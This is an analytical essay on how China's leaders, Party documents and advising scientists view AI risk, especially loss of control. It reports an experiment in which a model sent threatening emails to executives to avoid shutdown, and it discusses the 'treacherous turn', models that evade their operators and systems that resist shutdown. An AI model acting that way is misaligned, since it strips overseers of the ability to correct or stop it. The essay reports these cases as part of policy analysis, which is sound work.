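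### Seven readings of one text

Soon after the 2025 session, DigiChina asked specialists how they interpreted it. The table lists six of their answers, published in DigiChina's *Forum*, alongside the anonymous analysis in ChinaTalk. Together they are a small test of whether experts agree when they read the same official text.

| Reader | What the reading relies on | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Kristy Loke, independent researcher | The "new whole-of-nation" system and the stress on applications | China wants to win by adopting AI widely, not by racing to AGI |
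| Paul Triolo, Asia Society | The call to concentrate on chips and basic software | Leaders see falling behind as an existential threat and are competing for supremacy |
| Helen Toner, CSET | The missing topics and the choice of lecturer | Messages on AI have hardly changed |
| Johanna Costigan, Paulson Institute | The call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in science | Officials tacitly support AGI if it is useful and has basic safeguards |
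| Scott Singer, Carnegie Endowment | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" and the measures that follow | This is Xi's most direct statement on AI safety so far, and regulation is imminent |
| Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, Concordia AI | The same paragraph, compared with earlier documents | Xi amplified existing priorities without changing direction |
| ChinaTalk's anonymous analyst | The same paragraph and both lecturers' records | Safety-minded experts are being heard at the top, but only actions will show whether leaders are serious |

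The readers agreed that AI was a high priority, and those who discussed industrial policy agreed that Xi wanted China to depend less on foreign technology. Beyond that, they mostly focused on the parts related to their own work. Singer, Wagner and Zhou study AI safety and based their interpretations on the risk paragraph. Triolo, who follows the technology rivalry with the United States, quoted the sentence about chips and did not discuss the one about risk.

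Toner and ChinaTalk's analyst drew nearly opposite conclusions from the choice of Zheng Nanning. Toner called him an "old-school" researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition, and took his selection as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest models. The ChinaTalk analyst noted that both AI lecturers had spoken about risks, and compared Xi's "hand-chosen experts" to Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning who warn that AI could be catastrophic.

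Both inferences assume that Xi wanted a particular kind of scientist. But institutions usually nominate the speakers, and Zheng's seniority alone made him an obvious candidate. He is a former president of his university and helped found China's first AI institute in 1986, according to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*. Someone planning a Politburo lecture might well choose him without thinking about AGI or extinction.

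The disagreement over "public good" is easier to settle, because the Chinese text fits ChinaTalk's reading better than Singer's. Singer wrote that Xi had borrowed the phrase "global public good" from international discussions of AI safety, including a statement that Chinese and foreign scientists issued in Venice in 2024, and took this as a sign that their ideas were reaching the leadership. But Xi's Chinese phrase means "international public good", and ChinaTalk attributes the mistranslation to Xinhua's English report. The scientists had also called AI *safety* a public good, whereas Xi was talking about AI itself and the benefits of sharing it with other countries. The ChinaTalk analyst thought Xi's wording might still have come from the scientists, but read the passage mainly as an offer to countries that adopt Chinese technology.

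Costigan's reading has a similar problem. The "paradigm shift" in the readout is a change in how scientists do research, with AI as the tool, and ChinaTalk's analyst reads it that way. Costigan also had other evidence that the idea was spreading in official circles, a *People's Daily* article that applied the phrase to AI itself. But Xi's sentence gives little reason to think he supports AGI, and no reason to think he opposes it. Loke took the emphasis on applications to mean that China was not racing towards AGI, which is more plausible, though a government could want both applications and AGI.

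On risk, Singer saw signs of growing momentum for AI safety in China, while Toner saw few signs that the Politburo had updated its thinking. Wagner and Zhou took a position between the two. They considered "unprecedented" a first for the leadership and a sign of elevated concern, and they thought it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the session had covered the dangers of the most advanced systems. They also found forerunners of the monitoring and emergency systems in ethics guidelines from 2021 and in a February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan. These forerunners and the disaster session show that the wording was already in use, which weakens ChinaTalk's stronger claim that it shows the influence of particular safety experts.

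That last possibility bears on whether the leaders even know the argument about loss of control. The members who attended the April 2025 session may have had a chance to hear it, but outsiders can't tell without the text of the lecture.

Several observers connected the session with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models drew worldwide attention in December 2024 and January 2025. The connection is plausible but uncertain, because invitations usually go out three to six months before a session. For the 25 April session, that would have been between late October and late January, so the Politburo may have chosen AI as the topic before DeepSeek became famous. Xi's staff could still have revised his remarks later.

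### Which expectations came true

Loke's expectation that adoption would guide policy has held up well. The State Council later set its adoption targets under the "AI+" programme. The prediction was fairly safe, though, because officials were already using the name "AI+". Within days of the session, Zhejiang's Party secretary promised to accelerate "AI+" initiatives.

Triolo was right that core technology would remain a priority. At a session on future industries in January 2026, Xi again called for using the whole-of-nation system and for greater efforts on key technologies, according to the official text reprinted by Fujian University of Technology (2026). But this doesn't show that Triolo was right about the motive, because Xi had asked for much the same in 2018, before the American chip controls that Triolo thought Xi was responding to.

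Singer expected regulation to follow soon, and Geopolitechs expected it over the coming years. The rules have since expanded, to companion chatbots for example, so the general expectation has come true. It is much less clear that the session had anything to do with this. Wagner and Zhou pointed out that the agencies responsible for standards already had detailed plans, and doubted that Xi's remarks would speed them up much. The first measures Lingua Sinica mentions aimed to improve the public's digital skills.

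Toner judged that little had changed, and Costigan that officials quietly support AGI. These judgements can't be scored in the same way, because neither of them named an event to look for. None of the seven gave a probability or a date. The expectations that came true were mostly that existing policies would continue, which would have been a good guess even without the readout.

A later session is also weak evidence that warnings about AI had not become a fixed part of Xi's message. In July 2026, he told the Politburo to expand the military use of unmanned and intelligent technology and gradually build an "intelligent" military system. Xinhua's readout does not mention the risks of doing so, but military readouts are short and focus on fighting power, so Xi may have said more at the session.

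## What have Xi and the central Party documents said about AI risk?

Xi and the central Party bodies have said a good deal about AI risk outside the two study sessions. In May 2023 they were discussing the security of internet data, and by July 2026 Xi was speaking in public about losing control of AI. The change is real but smaller than it seems in English translation, because officials copied much of the language they used between those dates from older documents.

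### Five texts and their readers

| Text | Main readers | Wording on risk | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout of the National Security Commission, 30 May 2023 | Security officials | 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平 ("improve the security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence") | Right after a call to protect political security |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Foreign governments | 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 ("ensure that AI always remains under human control") | In a paragraph on testing AI for risks |
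| Decision of the Third Plenum, July 2024 | Party and state officials | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 ("institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence") | At the end of a paragraph on public safety |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Ministries and provinces | "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" | Spread over several sections |
| Xi's speech at the World AI Conference, 17 July 2026 | Foreign leaders, the AI industry and the Chinese public | 失控 ("loss of control") | In a speech whose second of four points was risk |

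The May 2023 readout mentions AI only in the short clause about internet data. Members of the commission, which Xi chairs, heard that China must prepare for "worst-case and extreme scenarios", but these concerned national security in general. The readout is easy to over-read, partly because hundreds of scientists and executives abroad signed a statement on the same day that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Associated Press's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures* (2023) covers the two events together.

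The same news report quotes a Beijing newspaper on the need to assess AI's potential risks, protect the people's interests and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable. The report presents this need as one the meeting had reinforced. Xi used almost the same words to the Politburo in 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of foreign leaders in Beijing, according to People's Daily (2024). It opens with a warning that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee and a statement that AI governance bears on the fate of all humanity (攸关全人类命运). It also opposes exclusive blocs and unilateral measures that hold back other countries' AI. China had good diplomatic reasons to publish this text whether or not its leaders were worried about AI risk.

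### What the plenum put next to AI

The Third Plenum decision was written for domestic use, which makes it better evidence. Its 50 pages list about 300 reforms to complete by 2029. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, found four mentions of AI. Two treat it as an industry to develop and a field for international cooperation. A third, in a passage on the internet and public opinion, calls for officials to improve how they develop and manage generative AI. The fourth is the safety clause, which could also be translated as "establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system".

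Matt Sheehan (2024) used the safety clause's position in the document to work out what *anquan* means there. The clause is in a large section on national security, in a paragraph that starts with emergency response and disaster relief, then covers industrial accidents, food and medicines, and biosecurity. The last sentence of the paragraph deals with cybersecurity and AI. The document covers content control elsewhere, with generative AI. Sheehan therefore ruled out content control "with confidence" as the clause's meaning, and concluded that the leaders had in mind large-scale threats to public safety.

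His argument that the drafters did not mean content control is strong, because they covered that subject elsewhere, where it obviously belonged. The official English version also supports him a little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) points out that the Party's translators chose "safety", although they had used "security" in some earlier documents.

It is harder to say what the clause refers to. The item closest to it is cybersecurity, so an analyst could just as well conclude that the leaders feared hackers. The paragraph also covers tainted food and factory accidents, which kill people without threatening humanity. An analyst who infers meaning from position here should do the same for May 2023, when AI came right after political security. That would suggest that the leaders were then thinking about dissent.

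If Sheehan is right, official explanations of the clause should discuss dangers to public safety. An explainer that accompanied the decision instead mentioned jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations". A later article in the *People's Daily* fits his reading better, because it called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable.

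Zhuang Rongwen, the head of the internet regulator, discussed the decision with Xinhua on 12 August. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, he promised standards for safety testing and emergency response, but the misuses he named were leaks of personal information, fake information and violations of intellectual property. This is only weak evidence against Sheehan's reading, because the interview was about the internet and Zhuang may have been explaining the decision's passage on generative AI.

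Chinese scholars also see more than one purpose in the clause. *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* is by Zhang and Li (2025), of a state research institute for industrial economics. They call the new system both a necessary response to AI's risks and a way to remove institutional constraints and release new economic growth. Their English title uses "security" where the Party's translators used "safety".

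When the decision came out, Sheehan called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. A month later, after reading the commentaries, he described the picture as mixed. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) judges that AI safety had moved rapidly up the Party's agenda, but traces the idea of an oversight system to the October 2023 initiative. If so, the plenum was adopting an existing proposal, which is still a meaningful step because officials have to carry out the plenum's decision.

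### Is Xi an "AI doomer"?

In August 2024 The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* brought a much bolder reading to a wide audience. The article uses "doomer" for someone who believes that AI, left unchecked, poses an existential risk to humanity. It describes a Chinese elite divided between doomers and "accelerationists", and says that at the plenum Xi gave his clearest signal yet that he took the doomers' concerns seriously.

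Part of the evidence was a study guide to the plenum, written for Party officials. According to the article, the guide says China should "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety". It also says that AI will determine "the fate of all mankind" and must therefore always be controllable, and that regulation should come before trouble arises.

How far the guide reflects Xi's own opinion depends partly on who wrote it. The Economist reports that Xi "is said to have personally edited" the guide, but doesn't give its title. *AI Policy in China* (Ng 2024), a talk by a member of Concordia AI, describes the official study materials as co-edited by Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee. But these leaders are unlikely to have drafted explanations of 300 reforms themselves. Teams at two Party publishing houses produced another guide to the same decision,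 *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution* (English version from CSIS). Xi's name as editor would mean that the text had very senior approval, but not that he chose the wording.

The line about growth was probably about AI rather than the economy in general, although Xi regularly gives security and growth equal weight. Concordia AI reports that the guide makes the same point when discussing AI safety, and Ng describes a section on AI safety that calls for forward-looking prevention.

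The more serious objection is that these are stock phrases, and it holds up well against older documents:

- **Growth and safety.** In June 2013, after a fire at a poultry plant killed more than 100 people, Xi said that development must never come at the cost of human lives. Officials have used versions of this line about industrial accidents ever since.
- **Prevention.** Concordia AI translates the guide's advice as "forward-looking prevention and constraint-based guidance". The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 has the same pair (前瞻预防与约束引导), followed by a call to minimise risk and keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.
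- **The fate of mankind.** This is very close to the opening of the October 2023 initiative. There, however, it is the *governance* of AI that bears on humanity's fate, which is a milder claim than saying that AI will determine it.

The most alarming line in the article was ten months old, and the advice on prevention was seven years old. An official could therefore have compiled most of the quoted passage from earlier material, even if top leaders had no new thoughts about AI.

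Drafters still have to choose which stock phrase to use. They could have used the old Party saying that puts development first, a version of which the science minister, Yin Hejun, used earlier in 2024 to press for faster progress in AI. The guide uses the cautious line instead. According to Ng, it also refers favourably to the European Union's AI legislation, the international AI safety summits and some American safety standards. None of that was available to copy in 2017. The drafters evidently knew the foreign debate and thought officials should hear about it.

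The guide is decent evidence that AI safety had become an approved subject for policy, and that people who draft texts for the leadership knew about the international discussion of extreme risks. It is not nearly enough to show that Xi believes AI could destroy humanity. The Economist itself reports that most Chinese security officials saw falling behind the United States as the bigger danger.

The article's mention of "study sessions for party leaders" in the spring of 2024, which dealt with AI's dangers and ways of keeping it in check, may be more important than the guide. No published Politburo session that year was about AI. The article may mean sessions for less senior leaders. It could also mean the unlisted thirteenth Politburo session, which would have taken place between February and May, but only the timing suggests this.

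### A plan for officials and a speech for the world

The 15th Five-Year Plan sets policy for 2026 to 2030. The legislature approves such plans, but they follow recommendations from the Central Committee. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) counts 30 mentions of AI in the plan. The plan calls for risk management throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, much as Xi did at the April 2025 study session. The previous plan mentioned AI safety technology only briefly.

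The only AI risks the planners gave as examples were data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, though they also mentioned the effect on jobs several times. They called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", which would be surprising if the leadership were alarmed by very capable AI. But the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, so the goal may be less ambitious than it sounds.

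Ministries take their targets and budgets from this plan, so its omission of loss of control is stronger evidence of the leaders' priorities than the same omission from a speech would be. Concordia AI suggests the omission may not reflect a lack of concern, because a document meant to last five years should describe general mechanisms rather than particular risks. For example, a monitoring system built for deepfakes could later be used to detect models that evade their operators. Even so, if the leaders had wanted ministries to start preparing for loss of control in March 2026, the plan would have been a natural place to tell them.

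Four months later, Xi used the term "loss of control" (失控) about AI in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was the first time he had attended in person, and state media published the full text. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identifies this as his first known mention of loss of control specifically about AI. In January he had raised the idea at a Politburo study session, but about future technologies in general.

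Xi also asked his audience four questions. The first, in the Chinese text printed by People's Daily (2026), was 当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？ ("When machines begin to think, how should humans get along with them?"). The second was how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms take part in decisions. Xinhua's English report, *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026), translates *anquan* here as "security".

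After this speech, it is hard to argue that Xi has never encountered the idea of losing control of AI, but it is less clear what he understands by it. Arcesati doubts that the speech shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. She finds one hint of such concern in Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks (内生和衍生), since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself.

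That hint is fairly weak, because a committee under the internet regulator had already used "inherent" in a 2024 risk framework to cover problems such as models whose reasoning nobody can explain. The committee listed AI competing with humans for control last, after the inherent risks.

Other official writing from the same month used a broader idea of human control. Arcesati cites an essay in the Party's main theoretical journal, published the day before the speech, that included preserving human judgement in this idea. A week after the speech, the *People's Daily* overseas edition answered Xi's question about technology and ethics with an article about students who let AI do their homework and forget how to think. Many people outside China share this worry, but it has little to do with the risk of an AI system that nobody can switch off.

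Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group was struck by how prominent the risks were. In earlier speeches by Chinese leaders, she writes, safety tended to come near the end or get only a dutiful mention. Xi had also spent more time on safety at a national science conference a few days before. Lu attributes the change to Chinese models now being close to the frontier. This could have made the dangers seem more real to China's leaders, or given them more reason to look responsible to foreign governments. Lu doesn't say which mattered more.

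Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. Those steps would be better evidence of leaders' concern about catastrophic risk than the speech's wording, if the tests looked for something other than forbidden content.

### How a phrase about human control reached Xi

The promise to keep AI under human control is older than the speech. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms for AI. One of them says people should have the right to decline an AI service, and to leave an interaction or stop a system at any time. It ends with the words 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下, "ensure that AI is always under human control".

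Sheehan considers this guidance the first hint that concern about frontier AI had entered policy, but notes that it was non-binding and came from a single ministry. In context it reads more like consumer protection. The right to switch a system off matters both to a user who wants to get rid of a chatbot and to an engineer whose system resists shutdown, but the engineer's problem is much larger.

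The October 2023 initiative used the same Chinese words, but after a demand that developers make their systems easier to explain and predict, which is closer to the technical problem of control. Leaders higher in the hierarchy then took up the phrase. In January 2024 Li Qiang, the Premier, told the World Economic Forum in Davos that human control was a red line. He said at the 2025 World AI Conference that humanity should always control AI, as Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* records. The industry minister made the same point in March 2026. Xi used the phrase in Shanghai that July and in Washington in September.

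This rise means the phrase is now the leadership's position, not just a committee's. Officials who want stricter testing can quote it in arguments with other ministries, and nobody is likely to contradict it openly. That could be useful even if Xi never gave the words much thought.

The repetition is very weak evidence of how worried he is, because using the phrase commits him to nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that worried leaders would adopt the phrase with a probability of 95% and unworried ones with a probability of 80%. An analyst who initially saw a 50% chance that the leaders were worried should then raise it to 54%. If the analyst treated the six uses from October 2023 to September 2026 as independent evidence, the estimate would rise to 74%, even though the later speakers were mostly repeating an approved line.

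### Human control and "overstretching" national security

In Shanghai, Xi stressed human control and then said that countries should "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". Both statements come under the second of his four points in Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). *Xi Jinping warns against creating 'new historical injustices' in AI era* (Ma, 2026) places the national security remark in the context of export controls and corporate blacklists. The obvious target was the United States, which restricts China's access to advanced chips on national security grounds.

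Xi's complaint about trade is poor evidence that he was insincere about keeping AI under control. A simpler explanation is that *anquan* means both safety and security, so a speechwriter covering AI and *anquan* would probably include both runaway machines and American export controls. The 2023 initiative had also combined human control with a protest against technological barriers. Still, Xi's passage on risk was partly about trade, and Xinhua translated its theme as "secure and controllable", not "safe".

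Xi's first point, encouraging open-source AI, may be harder to reconcile with a strong fear of losing control. Once a developer releases a model that anyone can download and run, nobody can recall all the copies, even if the model later proves dangerous. Schaefer takes the speech to mean that China isn't ready to give up open source, despite the safety concerns, because it offers a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology. Arcesati notes media reports that Beijing may restrict access to some Chinese models, but she can't tell whether it fears what the models might do or fears giving away valuable know-how.

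## What do the scientists who advise the leadership tell us about its views?

Xi's speeches don't reveal who explained the idea of losing control of AI to him, or how. The likeliest people are Chinese scientists, and several of the most eminent have said in public that it could end in disaster. Outsiders often reason from these scientists to the leaders in three steps:

1. Some of China's top AI scientists worry about losing control of AI.
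2. China's leaders chose, praised or listened to these scientists.
3. The leaders therefore share the worry, or at least know about it.

The first step is true of several of the scientists. The second is harder to check, because outsiders know who sits on which committee but almost nothing about what the members say there. The third is plausible only in its weaker form, which is that the leaders have probably come across the argument.

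There are decent reasons to study what the scientists say. Sheehan points out that technology executives dominate debates about AI policy in the United States, whereas in China academics fill the government's advisory bodies and help to develop policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also argues for reading what prominent researchers say, on the grounds that not all Chinese policy comes down from Xi. But these are reasons to treat the scientists as a guide to policy, not necessarily to Xi's own views, because a ministry can adopt a professor's idea without anyone on the Standing Committee having thought about it.

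### Who is worried

Andrew Yao is the clearest case. He spent thirty years at American universities, won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and returned to China in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University. He began to mention AI safety in talks around 2020, and did so more often and more urgently from 2023. In 2025 he spoke of "existential risks" from large language models, according to Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*. His example was a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid a shutdown. (This was probably Anthropic's experiment with a fictional company.)

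Yao also co-wrote one of the best-known warnings on the subject, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024). It lists an "irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous systems among the dangers. Its other authors include Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the search company Baidu who now runs an AI institute at the same university.

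A signature on a joint paper is weaker evidence of a person's views than their own words. The paper called on big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At a forum in Shanghai in July 2024, Zhang suggested 10%, according to a summary by the forum's host, Concordia AI (2024). But he named loss of control and existential risk among his concerns, so he evidently agreed with the paper's general warning. Xue's remarks at the same forum were milder. He talked about the tension between developing AI and governing it, and asked for more safety research and more contact between experts.

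Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has been blunter, telling the United Nations Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. At the Shanghai forum he discussed red lines for AI and the difficulty of controlling systems that evolve by themselves.

Zhu Songchun is at the other end of the range. He directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, and in 2023 he proposed that China pursue AGI with the determination it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. He is also sceptical of the current state of AI research. In April 2025 he called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance", and complained that the fuss over large models had pushed basic research aside. Neither the proposal nor the criticism addresses the argument about loss of control, so it would be a stretch to cite Zhu as having considered and rejected it.

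Since October 2023, worried Chinese and Western senior researchers have met regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety to agree on joint statements. Yao and three other Chinese computer scientists attended the first meeting. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai.

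The Beijing statement is good evidence that Chinese scientists understand the problem and will sign a public statement about it, but poor evidence of what anyone will do. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, also signed it. By November 2026, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Zhipu could reply that people will approve each step, so this may not break the promise, but it is very close to what worried the signatories.

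### What a post or a letter shows

Some of these people hold official positions. Xue chairs the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI and several other high-level bodies. Zhu made his 2023 proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a large advisory assembly. Yao's influence seems to depend more on his reputation, which Sheehan thinks carries significant weight in policy circles. Zeng has served on a UN advisory body, and Zhang, like Yao, was an adviser to the international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio led. These international roles are better evidence of standing abroad than of access in Beijing.

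Xue's committee provides the best-documented link between an adviser and Xi, because it published the sentence about human control that Xi's initiative later repeated. But outsiders don't know what Xi's drafters thought the sentence meant.

Xi's letter to Yao is much weaker evidence, though people have read a lot into it. Xi wrote it in June 2024, in reply to a letter from Yao, who had been teaching at Tsinghua for twenty years. The published text is about Yao's patriotism, training talented students, combining disciplines and making China self-reliant in science. It doesn't mention the dangers of AI, though an outsider who knows that Yao warns about extinction could easily take it as a sign that Xi agrees with him. Xi had ample reason to praise a Turing Award winner who left Princeton for Beijing, whatever Yao thought about losing control of AI. The letter does show that Yao's warnings had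 not put him out of favour, which matters because some opinions can end careers in China's system.

A leader might also have heard Yao's views in other ways. Chen Jining, who joined the Politburo in 2022, was president of Tsinghua from 2012 to 2015, while Yao was teaching there, so the two almost certainly met. But Yao only began to discuss AI safety publicly around 2020, after Chen had left. In July 2024 Chen and the Premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the opening of the World AI Conference. At the same conference, Yao and Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. It is unclear whether either politician stayed for those talks.

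Officials set the topic of a Politburo lecture and check the text beforehand, so a lecture on developing and supervising AI shows what the leadership wanted its members to hear. The members may also learn something from it, but outsiders can't tell whether they do. That weakens the choice of lecturer as evidence, though it looks stronger than the evidence above because the lecture was specifically about AI and Xi attended.

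Zheng Nanning, the 2025 lecturer, is an example of how little a scientist's record can establish. In a 2017 paper he and his colleagues argued that machines could never completely replace people, however intelligent they became, and proposed building human judgement into AI systems. Their main reason was that human life is too uncertain for machines to handle alone. This is nearly the opposite of fearing that machines will become too capable, though a reader looking for concern about control will also find it in the paper.

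It is also unsurprising that both lecturers had spoken about risks at some point. Suppose ten scientists are senior enough to lecture the Politburo on AI, and six of them have warned about its dangers. If Xi's staff picked two without considering their opinions, there would be a one-in-three chance that both had given such warnings.

### Gao Wen in 2021

Analysts have relied on Gao more than on any other scientist, and his case best shows what can go wrong when they do. He directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and has been a dean at Peking University. In 2021 he co-wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

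The authors argued that an AGI would obey people at first, but might then design its own rules for improving itself, do so more efficiently than its makers could, and end up far beyond human understanding. They used the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "treacherous turn" for the point at which a system that behaved well while it was weak stops doing so. They warned that people could not infer an AGI's later reliability from its behavior in early tests. Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

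Sheehan called the paper an early sign that some of China's most influential scientists were thinking about catastrophic risk. That seems right, and he added that it was unclear whether such concerns had reached the government. Gao lectured the Politburo in October 2018, but the journal didn't receive the paper in which he predicted catastrophe until April 2021. Xi's staff therefore can't have chosen him because of the paper, and it is weak evidence that he told the Politburo to expect a catastrophe.

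It is also unclear how much of the paper is Gao's. The journal's Chinese-language record lists seven authors, with Gao last. In computer science that place often goes to the most senior author, who may have supervised the work without writing much of it. The reference list includes four works by another author, Huang Tiejun, and none by Gao. The famous sentence also resembles Bostrom's work. The paper cites his book *Superintelligence*, which has a chapter called "Is the default outcome doom?", and the authors may have been summarising for Chinese engineers an argument that was already well known. But Gao later lectured on the subject himself, so he was not an author in name only.

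The paper is more relevant to policy because the Academy, which advises the government, paid for it as part of a consulting project on AI strategy. Gao's group was therefore writing for officials or people close to them. The project was also about self-reliance (its title combines *anquan* with the phrase for technology that doesn't depend on foreigners), but the group still discussed machines turning on humanity.

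### "Development is paramount"

At the World AI Conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility. He went further on 2 December 2026, when he told a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that "Development is paramount" and that China should not adopt restrictions that hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another". The *South China Morning Post* reported this the next day, and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) contains a longer version of the quotation.

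Gao was responding to two essays published on 30 November by Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Both wrote that AI was advancing worryingly fast and that their companies had slowed their own work. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei also wanted a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

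*Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Gao said restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals. Those are roughly the systems that the 2021 paper was about. The slogan leaves out this important part of his remarks, so someone who read only the slogan might conclude that Gao was worried in 2021 but no longer is.

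There is little sign that he changed his mind about the danger itself. In July 2024 he proposed making models easier to interpret, controlling their values, setting technical standards and cooperating internationally, and all four proposals are in the 2021 paper. Calling AGI distant was consistent with his earlier view, since something can be both far off and dangerous, and the paper had already cited scientists who expected AGI to take decades. In Hong Kong he still wanted regulators to concentrate on making AI trustworthy.

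His emphasis did change. In 2021 he and his co-authors complained that Chinese researchers and companies paid too little attention to the security of AGI compared with its development. In 2026 he was telling people not to let worries get in the way of development. The audience may explain much of this change. Nobody had asked China to slow down in 2021, and an engineering journal was a safe place to discuss superintelligence. By December 2026 the heads of two American companies had made that request, and one of them also wanted tighter limits on China's access to chips. The foreign ministry had already criticized Amodei in response in September, the Associated Press reported. As a member of a national advisory committee, he would have contradicted his government by publicly endorsing a slowdown. He might or might not be franker in committee.

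State media coverage doesn't support treating Gao as delivering an official message. Xinhua's report on the forum, *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (Xie, 2026), quotes four university and government officials and mentions neither Gao nor a slowdown. *“2026人工智能合作与治理国际论坛”在香港举行* (2026), which Legal Daily reprinted from the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, quotes the same four. These reports are short and ceremonial, so the omission may mean nothing. But Xinhua was in Hong Kong and could have quoted Gao's answer to the Americans if Beijing had wanted to publicise it.

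Outsiders probably misread Gao twice, by treating first one alarming sentence and then one dismissive sentence as his whole opinion. Taken together, his statements suggest he thinks that a self-modifying AGI would be extremely dangerous, that the danger can be dealt with by technical means, and that it doesn't justify slowing the whole field. Amodei would agree with the first of these views. The 2021 paper cites *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 paper with Amodei as first author.

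Xue Lan came close to pointing out a weakness in this position while moderating the Hong Kong panel. He warned that a model breaking through its limits might surprise even the top developers. If so, a rule that applies only to systems that rewrite their own goals may take effect too late. Gao had written in his own paper that early tests were no guide to an AGI's later behaviour, so he has reason to take the objection seriously. According to Kanchwala, the panellists also agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, which makes it harder to assume that the danger is distant.

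All of this is evidence about Gao. The argument from advisers treats their views as the leadership's, as does the headline of Kanchwala's article, which calls Gao and the other panellists "Chinese leaders".

### From hearing to believing

Leaders listen to many advisers and have to choose between them, so supporting a scientist does not necessarily mean agreeing with him. Xi's government has honoured Yao, who wants far more work on safety, and has also funded Zhu's programme to build AGI. The simpler explanation than Xi holding both views is that the state supports eminent scientists because they are useful, and lets them disagree.

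Fu thinks that the leadership is increasingly taking the concerns of Chinese AI sceptics into account. The clearest example in his article is from July 2025, when Xi asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Academics had been warning about the same duplication, so Xi may well have been listening to them, although he probably already knew about overcapacity from China's experience with solar panels and electric cars. The example suggests that the leadership will listen to advisers about AI, but the concern was wasted money, so it doesn't suggest that the leadership has listened to them about loss of control.

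Better evidence appeared in November 2026, when *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Gao and his co-authors had used the idea of an intelligence explosion five years earlier, when mainly specialists in China discussed it. Sheehan, quoted by jacquesthibs, considers the *Qiushi* warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. It is now hard to believe that China's top leaders don't know the argument. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion rather than the leadership's. Gao's remarks in Hong Kong two weeks later were consistent with the article.

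Outsiders who talked with people in China's AI field that summer came away with a different impression. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the authorities as still focused mainly on information security and political content, and predicts that proposals about loss of control will win little support. This assessment is more about regulators than the Politburo, and it predates the *Qiushi* article.

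The scientists' views on AI risk may not have spread far, even at their own universities. In 2024 the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, published a survey of roughly a thousand students at Tsinghua and Peking University, where Yao and Gao work. Most of the students thought AI would do more good than harm, and most wanted the government to regulate it, but they ranked it last among the listed threats to human survival, behind dangers such as nuclear war and climate change. Some of these students may run ministries in thirty years, but they are a poor guide to what the Politburo thinks now. Its members are decades older, get briefings that no student sees, and formed their opinions of AI under different pressures. The survey is also two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

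## Do China's rules and institutions treat loss of control as a real danger?

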